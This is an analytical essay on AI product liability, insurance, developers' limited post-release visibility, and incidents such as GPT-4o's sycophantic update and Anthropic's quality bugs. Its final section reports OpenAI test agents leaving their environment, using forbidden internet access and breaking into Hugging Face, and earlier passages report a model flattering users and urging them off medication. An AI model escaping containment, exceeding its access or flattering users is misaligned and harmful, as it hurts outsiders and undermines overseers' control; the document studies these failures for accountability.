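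Liability can also affect safety by raising the price of new products. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that liability expenses in the aircraft industry rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986 and reduced sales of new aircraft by 90%. Pilots kept flying old planes, and Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led some people to buy homebuilt planes, which have more accidents and more deaths.

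Liability may not have caused the whole fall in sales, because the same decade brought an oil shock and a deep recession. AOPA, an American pilots' association, says most makers reported that their insurance costs fell very little after the 1994 law reduced their liability, though those costs became more stable. Still, production recovered soon after the law passed, which supports the view that liability had held it back.

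Neither study measures whether liability makes the design of new aircraft safer, which is the effect that matters most for AI. Helland and Tabarrok deliberately hold design constant, and Nelson and Drews study what happened as fewer new aircraft entered the fleet. The 1994 law also provides little evidence about design, because makers are still liable for a new aircraft's first 18 years.

Liability could also make hosted models much more expensive, and some customers would then run an open-weight model themselves, much as some pilots turned to homebuilt planes. An ageing fleet is less of a concern with AI, since a light aircraft can fly for 50 years and a hosted model seldom stays in use for long.

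### Where liability made people safer

Some of the best evidence in favour of liability comes from workplaces. American employers pay for work injuries through compulsory workers' compensation insurance, and many pay higher premiums if their workers have more accidents. Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, estimated that the rate of fatal accidents at work would be more than 20% higher without this insurance. The employers' response appeared to outweigh any reduction in care that more generous compensation could cause among workers. The estimate depends on a statistical model of how death rates vary with benefits, since the researchers could not observe the same workplaces without insurance.

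More recent evidence comes from hospitals. Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas limited the damages patients could receive for pain and suffering and other non-financial harm. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that preventable adverse events in hospitals then became more common than in comparison states. The states did not adopt these limits at random, and they may have differed from the comparison states in other ways. But preventable harm to patients is closer to deployment safety than the outages and repairs counted in studies of software and engines.

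The evidence from driving is less clear. Nearly a dozen studies of liability and road accidents have produced mixed results, according to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship.

Employers and hospitals are much like the European lenders who kept a share of their loans. They control the place where the accident happens and learn about most serious injuries, so when they have to pay, they have a good idea of what to change. Drivers also have control, but they already risk their own lives, and many have insurance that pays for the damage they do to others.

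### When product liability is worth its cost

Even if liability makes products safer, its costs may outweigh its benefits. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, calculate that for every dollar an injured person receives through the American courts, about another dollar goes to legal and administrative expenses. They argue that liability often adds little safety, because customers and regulators already put pressure on companies that sell dangerous products.

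They support this with studies of three industries. The fatal accident rate of light aircraft fell more slowly after liability costs rose than before. Five case studies of vehicle safety, including one of the Ford Pinto's exploding fuel tanks, found that manufacturers acted mainly because of reputation and regulators, though lawsuits may have sped up some changes. Lawsuits over a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from about two a year in the late 1970s to 217 a year in the mid-1980s. The vaccine stayed the same, but its price rose twentyfold and more than a million fewer preschool children received it.

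This evidence is weaker than it looks. The aircraft studies compare trends over decades in which much else changed, and few new designs can have entered the fleet after sales collapsed. The vaccine's makers may not have had a safer version to sell. Polinsky and Shavell themselves describe the empirical literature as limited, and Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) defend product liability in a reply to them.

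Their argument is more useful for deciding which products liability suits than as a case against liability in general. They consider liability more worthwhile for products that sell in small numbers, which get less attention from the press and regulators, and for harm to strangers rather than customers. A pizza parlour loses business if its food poisons people but probably not if its delivery van hits a pedestrian. Exxon's revenue rose in the quarter after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* caused a huge oil spill in 1989.

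Chatbots are among the most widely used products in the world, so the case for liability looks weak on the first test. But Polinsky and Shavell make an exception for harm that is infrequent or hard to trace to its source, because customers can't avoid a danger they don't know about. The man who took bromide was a ChatGPT customer, but other customers would find it hard to learn from his case how often such answers occur. The patient in the hospital example is a stranger to the model's developer, which will lose business over the allergic reaction only if the hospital or the software firm finds out that the model was at fault and switches to another. The case for liability is therefore stronger for models inside other companies' products than for chatbots that developers run themselves.

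### AI cases in American courts

Even so, most American lawsuits over harm from AI concern developers' own chatbots. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 new complaints against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October 2026, eight from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs.

The states allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents, and that its products gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions and promoted or failed to discourage suicide. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Florida had sued in June. Its complaint alleges that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and suicides, and it seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, according to Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. By then more than 20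 cases against OpenAI were pending. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, has settled claims against it. A settlement gives the plaintiffs money and may lead the company to change its product, but other developers do not learn from it how much care the law requires.

So far, courts have ruled on which claims can go ahead. Stan reports that courts have refused to apply Section 230 to chatbots. This American law protects websites from liability for what their users post, but a chatbot's answers come from the company's own system. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against Character.AI over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Developers can no longer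 count on getting such cases dismissed at the start, which gives them a reason to take care even before anyone wins one.

The kind of care a developer takes depends on what the courts punish. The states' main charge against OpenAI is about what the company said about its chatbot. A company that loses on that point could make its chatbot safer or just stop describing it as safe. Changing the description is less likely to be enough against a claim of defective design, because the plaintiff can ask what a safer design would have looked like.

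### The new EU rules and two American bills

The EU's revised product liability directive applies to products that come onto the market from 9 December 2026. Under it, the patient could claim from the records-software firm and sometimes from the model's developer, including over a missing safety update. The directive makes such claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely. A patient might therefore win without being able to discover why a model recommended an ointment. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not purely financial losses such as the cost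 of bad tax advice.

It lets a court reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, as in the two-party example. But if someone else was at fault, such as the nurse who approved the draft, the manufacturer still owes the patient the full amount and has to try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law. This protects the patient, who had no say in the matter. How much reason the nurse and the hospital have to check the draft then depends on negligence claims, professional rules and whether the manufacturer tries to recover the money.

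A company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may remove this defence. The defence depends on what could have been discovered, so developers can't use it merely because they chose not to look. It could matter a great deal for foundation models, since researchers often find new kinds of failure after release.

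Two US bills from 2025 differ on whether developers or users should take most of the necessary care. Senators Durbin and Hawley's AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. Deployers would be liable mainly when they substantially change a system or deliberately misuse it. Senator Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools, provided that the developers publish documentation about their models and keep it up to date. The professionals would stay responsible for the advice they give.

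### Contracts and insurance

Companies can agree by contract who finally pays, whoever the law makes liable to the victim. Business software contracts commonly limit the supplier's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous year. Suppose the records-software firm pays a model developer $20,000 a year under such a contract, and a patient wins $100,000 from the firm because of a fault in the model. The firm can recover at most $20,000 from the developer. If patients always sue the software firm, even a rich developer behaves like the builder with assets of $20,000 in the earlier example and takes no care. Under EU law the patient could still sue the developer directly, but may not know that the developer exists.

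Contracts can also move costs to the developer. In 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims over their models' output. This kind of promise, an indemnity, makes sense for copyright because the developer chose the training data and the customer can't inspect it. Microsoft required customers to leave its safety filters on, so customers kept some responsibility. A developer could offer similar terms for medical harm, for example by covering hospitals that show nurses the patient's allergies next to each draft. But the developer would have to trust the hospital's account of what happened or get access to its records.

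Insurers face the same difficulty. The Texas insurers could consult each driller's record of violations. A company that insures a hospital's AI assistant can check whether the hospital has a policy on reviewing drafts, but it can hardly see whether nurses read them. The model may also change several times during a one-year policy, which makes past claims a poor guide. And insurers prefer independent risks, whereas one flaw in a popular model could cause claims from thousands of customers at once. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

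If general insurance policies exclude AI, hospitals and software firms will have to buy special cover, bear the losses themselves or use AI less. Special cover could improve safety if insurers tested the products and charged more for dangerous ones, and more so if they also received the incident reports that some laws now require. Without that information, compulsory AI insurance would mostly ensure that victims receive compensation, which is valuable but does little to prevent further accidents.

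### Which deployers resemble pilots

The aircraft studies support limiting a builder's liability when users have real control over accidents. Helland and Tabarrok are careful about generalising from these studies, because pilots work in a heavily regulated field and have plenty of safety information. A pilot also sees the weather, can decide not to fly, and is usually on board when something goes wrong. Few AI users have the same combination of information, control and personal risk.

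| Who uses or builds on the model | Can they see the danger in time? | Can they prevent the harm? | Who suffers it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software team that tests the code a model writes | Often | Yes | Often the team's own company |
| Records-software firm that selects what the model reads | Yes, if it tests for missing pages | Yes, for faults in the selection | Patients |
| Hospital whose nurses approve drafts | Sometimes | Partly | Patients |
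| Person who asks a chatbot for medical advice | Rarely | Yes, by asking a doctor | That person |
| Employer that screens applicants with a hiring tool | Rarely | Only by not relying on the tool | Applicants |

The software team is most like a pilot, because it can test the code before using it and will suffer from the outage if it doesn't. Making the developer pay for every bug would probably make the team test less. The records-software firm has as much control as a pilot over what the model reads but doesn't share the danger, so it needs liability to give it a reason to be careful. Protecting the model's developer from claims about missing chart pages would be sensible, as long as the patient can still claim compensation from the records-software firm and the firm can pay.

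The man who took bromide was himself at risk, but he couldn't see the danger. He could have asked a doctor, and a court might reduce his compensation because he didn't, but the AI's confident answer gave him little reason to think he needed to. Taking away such people's right to sue would give them a stronger motive to be careful without helping them tell which answers to distrust. A job applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects has even less control than a passenger, because the passenger chose to board.

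The nurse is the hardest case. In the ointment example, the nurse had the authority to stop the draft and could open the patient's chart, and a lawyer could argue that a pilot has no more control than that. But with a long queue of messages, opening every chart would use up most of the time the assistant was meant to save. If the software displayed the allergy beside the draft, the nurse could catch the mistake in seconds. Under a law like the RISE Act, the model's developer would escape liability by publishing the model's known weaknesses. Publishing them would make the nurse more like a pilot only if it led someone to put the right warning on the nurse's screen.

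## What developers can and cannot see after release

A developer can publish only the weaknesses it knows about. It finds some in tests before release and has to learn about the rest from use, but what it can see of that use depends on how people access the model. In the hospital example, the exchange about the sore wound could be stored on the developer's servers for a month, stored by a cloud company instead, or not stored.

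### Five routes to the user

Developers can see how people use their models most directly through their own chat products. Anthropic keeps questions and answers on its consumer plans, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). OpenAI is developing features to hide users' data even from its own employees, though automated systems would still check for serious misuse and could pass the most serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, to human reviewers. Users of these products can complain directly to the developer, which controls the model, the filters and the user interface. If the developer learned that people were asking about bromide, it could add a warning the same day.

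Other firms' software usually sends prompts to a developer's model and receives answers through a programming interface, or API. By default, OpenAI logs API prompts and answers for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people. It does not train on them unless the customer agrees. If a firm uses the model in hospital records software, the developer receives only the text that the firm sends. The developer can change the model or cut off the firm's access, but it cannot change the firm's software. Nurses and patients will probably complain to the hospital or the software firm rather than to the developer.

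Many firms rent models from a cloud company instead. Developers have no access to the accounts in which Amazon's Bedrock service runs their models, and Amazon does not pass them customers' inputs or outputs, according to the Amazon Web Services help page *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. The developer can supply a better version but depends on Amazon or the customer to tell it that the old one failed. But Anthropic also sells its own platform on Amazon's cloud, and it handles the retained data itself for customers who buy that version.

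Some business customers have contracts under which the developer keeps no data. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it will not keep prompts or answers after processing a request. Automated checks still examine each exchange as it is processed, but they cannot connect it with earlier ones. OpenAI has therefore built a system that looks for patterns across exchanges while the text stays in storage the customer controls. When the system raises an alert, the customer receives all of it, but OpenAI sees only the category and severity unless the customer shares more. Under OpenAI's terms, customers who keep their content out of its logs are also responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's rules.

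The publisher of downloadable weights doesn't automatically receive any information about how people use them. Tanjaya and Pratt, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, name the decentralised use of open models as one of five main obstacles to learning what foundation models do after release, and recommend research into ways to collect this information. Until such methods exist, the publisher has to rely on volunteers, journalists and lawsuits.

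| Route | Prompts and answers | Complaints | Outcome for the person affected | What the developer can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own chat product | Usually kept | Directly from users | Only if someone reports it | Model, filters, screen, accounts |
| API on default terms | Kept for a limited time | Mostly through the customer | Only if the customer passes it on | Model and access, not the application |
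| Third-party cloud | Often held by the cloud company | Through the customer or the cloud company | Only if one of them passes it on | The versions it supplies |
| Contract without retention | Not kept by the developer | Through the customer | Only if the customer passes it on | Model and access, not the application |
| Downloaded weights | None | From volunteers | Press reports or lawsuits | Future versions only |

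### What a log leaves out

Developers don't necessarily read the logs they keep. Anthropic says that, by default, none of its staff can read the stored conversations of business customers affected by its retention rules. Its automated systems flag suspicious conversations, a small group of approved reviewers may open those, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. OpenAI offers some healthcare customers an arrangement in which it encrypts the content it stores and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. The ointment exchange could therefore be on OpenAI's servers without any employee having permission to look at it.

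The automated systems also look mainly for misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons and signs that someone has stolen a customer's credentials. OpenAI also mentions AI agents that carry on after a user tells them to stop. These systems may not catch a polite recommendation of ointment, because it resembles none of these examples.

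Even if somebody read every exchange, the log of the bromide case would contain the question and the answer, but not the three months of eating sodium bromide or the hospital stay, unless the man came back and mentioned them. If he had used an application with a 30-day log, the exchange would have been deleted about two months before he reached the emergency department. In the ointment case, the developer's log would not show whether the nurse sent the draft, because she approves or rewrites it in the hospital's software.

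Logs show outcomes much better when a task's results come back into the conversation. When a model writes code and then runs the tests, the log shows whether they passed. A user who returns to complain about an error also leaves a record of it. Developers see least when people act on advice outside the conversation, which is how most medical, legal and financial advice can hurt them.

Combining the logs of all the organisations involved would help, but would not always be enough. Neumann and Singh compare such systems to a blended soup, in which a bad taste may come from a combination of ingredients that are fine separately. They add that the recipe can differ from one request to the next, because an AI agent may choose its tools while it works. An investigator would then need to know which tools the agent used for that request and what each one did.

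### Why tests before release cannot fill the gap

Developers need to see what happens after release because faults too rare to appear in a test can still do a lot of harm when a model is widely used.

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer with probability p, independently each time. The chance that n test questions produce no dangerous answer is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is only 5%:

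(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a model fails on a fraction p of questions, the chance that it answers n independent questions without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) for small p. Setting this chance to 0.05 gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A clean test of 3,000 questions shows only that the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million questions without a failure.

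A model that only just met this standard, with a true rate of one dangerous answer per million questions, would fail the test about 95% of the time, because three million questions would produce three dangerous answers on average. To have a 90% chance of passing, the model would need a true rate of about one in 28 million. If the test found one dangerous answer, the bound would rise to about 4.7/n, and the developer would need 4.7 million questions to support the same claim.

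Large developers can afford to generate three million answers, but a doctor who spent one minute marking each would need 50,000 hours, or nearly 28 working years. A second model could do most of the marking. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 1,000, the doctor would have about 3,000 to recheck, which would take about 50 hours. But the second model may have the same weaknesses as the first and fail to flag dangerous answers.

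The test prompts also have to resemble real use, and spending more does not guarantee that they will. If the records software leaves the allergy page out of one prompt in 500, but the developer tests only with complete charts, three million clean results would provide no evidence about how the model behaves when the page is missing. A representative sample of three million would include about 6,000 prompts without the page. Even if the model handled all of them well, the upper bound on its failure rate for such prompts would still be one in 2,000.

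Developers cannot easily test a representative sample of uses before release because those uses don't exist yet. Stein and Dunlop note that a model's performance may change when someone connects it to a web browser or another tool, and that nobody can foresee what happens when two AI systems interact. People who want to misuse a model also search for its failures, so a random sample of questions doesn't represent their behavior. Anthropic describes attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Even a very low failure rate on ordinary questions offers little protection against them.

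Test results also go out of date. *Covered Models*, Anthropic's list of models with extra safeguards, gives the dates 9 June 2026 for Claude Fable 5, 31 August for Fable 5.1 and 9 November for Fable 5.2. Each new version may fix some faults and introduce others, so a large test of one version doesn't establish how safe the next one is.

Testers can find rare faults far more easily when they know what to look for than when they sample at random. A team that suspects a problem with allergies can write 500 prompts about them and may find in an afternoon a fault that appears once in a million ordinary questions. But the team first needs a reason to suspect the problem, and a report from a hospital is an obvious one.

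After release, the questions are representative because real users ask them. A service that answers a million medical questions a day reaches three million in three days, but no one marks the answers. If the developer's staff read 3,000 exchanges chosen at random and find nothing wrong, the same formula gives an upper bound of one bad answer in 1,000. A complaint can lead them directly to the one bad exchange in a million, so a developer may gain more from a good way to receive complaints than from a longer log.

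### What the public record covers

Most public information about AI incidents comes from outsiders. Allmendinger and colleagues combined three public databases and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. About two-thirds came from an OECD monitor that groups news reports about the same event.

This is a little over two incidents a day for every kind of AI, from chatbots to self-driving cars. If chatbots answered 100 million questions a day and one answer in a million injured somebody, there would be 100 injuries a day, more than 40 times the daily number of incidents in the databases. The true rate could be much lower or higher, and we can't calculate it from the databases, because they count the harms that someone noticed and not how often harm was possible.

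News reports are also selective. They over-represent large companies in English-speaking countries and would rarely cover an allergic reaction to an ointment. The comparison with securities filings leaves out OpenAI, which has more reported incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's owner.

In that comparison, companies never disclosed the type of risk behind half the incidents, but Allmendinger and colleagues found that the undisclosed share fell from 68% for incidents in 2022 to 26% for those in the first half of 2026. Companies reported under 2% of the incidents in securities filings, but they may have told regulators, customers or readers of their websites about others, so this figure is weak evidence about how much companies know.

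Companies that had provided the AI system involved had already disclosed the type of risk in 58% of cases, compared with 24% for companies that only deployed it. Deployers disclosed less even though they are usually closer to the people who get hurt. The researchers suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products, which can miss the particular risks of AI. Whatever the reason, a developer would learn little about harm by reading its customers' filings.

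Developers also disclose little about ordinary use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items of information they could make public. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. Companies earned 25% of the available points for usage data and 29% for impact, which covers who uses the model and in which products. These scores were among the lowest for any subject. No company gave detailed figures on how much people used its main model.

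The fall from 58 to 40 probably exaggerates how much companies' behaviour changed. Of the 100 items, 55 were new, 9 were unchanged, and several of the rest were stricter. Seven companies prepared their own reports, down from 14 in 2024, so the researchers had to search for public information about the other six. The group of companies also changed. The models assessed were the companies' main ones in May 2025, and developers have since released several newer generations.

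A good score doesn't necessarily mean a developer sees much. A company could earn a point by stating that it lacked some information and naming who had it. IBM and Writer, which sell AI mainly to businesses, said they lacked information from deployers about how much customers used their models and for what. Yet they had the two highest scores for usage data, 80% and 100%. OpenAI scored 20%, but it almost certainly knows far more about how people use its models, because it runs one of the world's most popular chatbots.

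Later evidence suggests that leading developers have made significant progress in sharing usage information, but only moderate progress in reporting incidents and policy violations. *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with companies and civil society, bases this finding on more than 150 documents from or about 13 model providers. The public still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, lists the 13 providers, nine of which also appear in the Transparency Index.

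The review's ratings are judgements about progress in public documentation, so they cannot show how often models cause harm or what companies know privately. The summary also rates other providers' progress on usage information as "limited" in one place and "moderate" in another. Its main conclusion doesn't depend on that rating and agrees with the Transparency Index's low scores for usage and impact.

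### Privacy, secrecy and choice

Developers and their customers have good reasons to keep some of this information private. People discuss illnesses, debts and crimes with chatbots, and hospitals cannot freely share patients' charts. Anthropic's business customers said they have to notify all their own customers and revise contracts if another company stores their data. Some must also follow rules about who may see legal advice or drug safety reports. Stein and Dunlop, who favour more monitoring, warn that government scanning of people's chats would limit political freedom. A software firm may also want to hide its prompts from a developer that could become a competitor.

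These objections are much stronger against collecting everybody's conversations than against reporting a failure. The hospital could tell the developer that a draft had recommended an ointment to an allergic patient, and that the prompt did not mention the allergy, without naming the patient or sending the chart. Privacy also need not prevent a developer from studying overall use, since Partnership on AI found that providers that host their own services can track how and why people use models without compromising privacy. Business secrecy may explain why a company doesn't publish what it knows, but it doesn't explain why a company never asks for this information.

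A developer can see more by making data sharing a condition of access, as a dispute in 2026 shows. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that June, it required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that Bedrock had previously kept customers' data from developers, but Fable 5 customers had to let Anthropic store their prompts and outputs, with human review.

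Many customers in regulated industries found this difficult to accept. In August OpenAI presented its own system as a way to serve its most advanced models without keeping data, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) explicitly contrasted this with Anthropic's approach. In September Anthropic announced a compromise designed with more than 100 customers. Automated systems still search for misuse over a period of time, but customers can keep the data in their own cloud storage, and alerts go to their staff. Anthropic still requires at least 30 days of retention by default for its strongest models, though eligible customers can temporarily use them without retention. Bedrock's terms have also changed, and AWS says it does not currently share customers' content with model developers.

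A developer with a model that customers badly want can bargain for more information, at least until a competitor offers better privacy, but a smaller developer would have less leverage. The dispute was only about detecting misuse in the text of exchanges. None of these retention terms calls for customers to tell the developer when an answer has hurt someone, although a hospital might find that easier to accept than handing over a month of messages.

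Developers cannot see some uses and effects of their models, whatever terms they offer. Logs will not include a patient who never learns that a model wrote the advice they received. If someone downloads a model and runs it offline, a contract cannot show the developer what happens on that computer. The developer chooses whether to release the weights, but afterwards it cannot regain its view of the copies.

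Developers control much of what else they can see after release. They decide what their automated checks look for, whether contracts ask customers to report injuries, and what feedback they invite. Partnership on AI found that providers prioritise feedback on security risks over broader safety concerns, so a researcher who bypasses a model's filters may get the developer's attention more easily than a nurse who notices a pattern of bad drafts.

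Developers have the least excuse for not knowing what happens to users of their own chat products, because they deal with those users directly rather than through a software firm or cloud company. They could ask people who had requested medical advice how things turned out, and offer a simple way to report harm. Many would ignore the question, and some would find it intrusive, but even a few answers would give the developer information that isn't in its logs.

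## What happened when AI developers ran their own systems

A developer that runs its own model comes close to having all four parts of operational responsibility. It sees failures, responds to them and controls the model, but it shares any harm with users and outsiders. If combining these responsibilities in one firm works as supporters expect, these developers should release fewer faulty models and quickly fix the faults they miss.

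### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

OpenAI rolled out an updated version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) adds that it encouraged users to stop taking their medication. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

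OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated tests generally looked good, as did an A/B test, in which a company gives a small number of users the new version and compares their ratings and behaviour with other users'. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and the hands-on tests did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet its release process included no test for it. The company had to weigh good ratings against a vague warning from its experts, and it released the model.

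The A/B test was very unlikely to reveal the problem, because people tend to like flattery. Suppose 1,000 people try the new version and 600 prefer it to the old one. If ten of the 600 prefer it because it supports their decision to stop taking their medicine, those ten still count in its favour.

User ratings had probably helped cause the fault too. OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding good responses, and for this update it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI could measure users' approval more easily than the quality of the model's advice, so approval gained influence over both the training and the decision to release the update.

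OpenAI's staff watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday they could tell that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they reduced the problem by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

Users' complaints played a large part in detecting the fault. Dai and colleagues point out that this fault was well suited to social media. It seemed to affect everyone, and people could easily produce funny or shocking examples. A fault that gave bad advice to a few hundred patients with a rare illness would have produced far fewer posts.

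OpenAI already knew, without hearing it from users, that flattery was undesirable. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its published specification for how models should behave had an entire section against sycophancy. But OpenAI did not require models to meet that standard before release.

A week after the release, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even small changes. It also said that behaviour problems, such as deception or unreliability, could block a release even if the A/B test results looked good.

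The rollback reversed the sudden increase in flattery, but GPT-4o still flattered users. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% with GPT-4o to less than 6%. Many users missed GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored it for subscribers within days. A developer that depends on its customers' approval can therefore face pressure to keep a fault as well as to fix it.

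### Faults that affected only some requests

Anthropic took much longer to find the faults in the systems that run its Claude models, which made the models worse in August and September 2025. According to status notices quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025), one fault affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and another affected some requests to two models from 26 August to 5 September. Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues* reports that one fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during the worst hour, on 31 August.

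A fault like this is hard for any one user to recognise. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are normally disappointing, and a fault affects one request in 100 and spoils half of those answers. The share of disappointing answers then rises to about 5.5%. A user who asks 20 questions a day would get about one disappointing answer a day with or without the fault.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules then slowed the investigation. In its review, quoted in Willison's *Anthropic*, the company explains that its controls limit when engineers may look at users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. Engineers therefore often could not examine the answers that users had complained about.

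Privacy was only one cause of the delay. When complaints increased on 29 August, staff did not connect them with a recent change of their own, according to a summary of the review in learn-anthropic.pages.dev's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). A list of recent changes would have helped without requiring anyone to read any conversations. Anthropic had found the causes and introduced fixes for each by 12 September, and it closed the incident on 17 September, according to the log in its *Model output quality* (2025).

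Anthropic also said that it never reduces a model's quality because of demand or server load. It had reason to deny this publicly, because a company that pays for its own computers can save money by giving customers slightly worse answers, much as Hart's bundled builder saves money on guards by using an electric fence. Customers can't tell whether worse answers come from a bug or from deliberate savings. Anthropic attributed the decline to bugs alone, and lowering quality to save on computing would have been a costly choice, since paying customers complained for a month.

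Customers went through something similar in the spring of 2026, when three new changes made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, perform worse. Zander, in *What Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem Reveals About Your Agent Harness*, dates the first to 4 March, when Anthropic reduced the amount of reasoning the tool does by default. The second contained a bug that kept deleting the record of the model's earlier reasoning, so the model lost track of why it had made its decisions. On 16 April, Anthropic told the model to write no more than 25 words between uses of its tools. This lowered quality by 3%, and the company reversed it four days later, according to tokenfeed.pages.dev.

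Anthropic's staff used Claude Code themselves, which should have given them the daily contact with a running product that Vogels valued at Amazon. But both the staff and the company's tests missed all three problems. According to InfoQ (2026), the staff were using a different setup from their customers. Running your own product is a much weaker check when customers use a different version.

The bugs also made customers reach their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic reset the limits for all subscribers as compensation, so it bore some of the cost. But a customer can notice reaching a limit early much more easily than a 3% fall in quality. These customers were also programmers who could test the model's output, while patients who receive a slightly worse draft from a hospital have no such way to check it.

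### Agents that went beyond their limits

The incidents with the most serious consequences for outsiders in 2026 happened while developers were testing their models before release. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI built the models, ran the tests and could stop them at any time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several warnings that its staff received. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports a further warning from 27 June.

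| Date in 2026 | What people at the two companies noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents with forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alarm led OpenAI's on-call staff to the agents' activity, but they let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security team opened an incident, made repairs and later let the tests resume |
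| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had found an intruder |
| 19 July | Another alarm led OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in it |

The warnings in May and June did not lead anyone to stop the tests. The people who led the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating, although another team had seen signs of both in May. Within OpenAI, some people had the information and others had the power to stop the tests, as might happen between two separate firms. On 27 June, however, the on-call staff had both. They traced the alarm to the agents and could have had the test stopped, but they judged this unnecessary.

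OpenAI now requires staff who respond to its most severe alarms to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An engineer who is unsure no longer has to persuade colleagues that the interruption is worthwhile. The company is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

Before July, OpenAI had monitors that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because the company had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour.

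OpenAI (2026) acknowledges that Hugging Face's staff had detected the intruder and begun to contain it before OpenAI contacted them. Four advocacy groups that sued OpenAI and other AI companies in November 2026 allege that OpenAI did not discover the incident until days after it happened (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*).

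OpenAI's own dates support that allegation. The agents first ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, eight days before the alarm that led OpenAI to investigate. *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026) had already relayed a Reuters report that an agent was loose for a week before the company noticed. The plaintiffs' broader claim, that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems, is still an allegation. The plaintiffs also cite news reports of other events, such as access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

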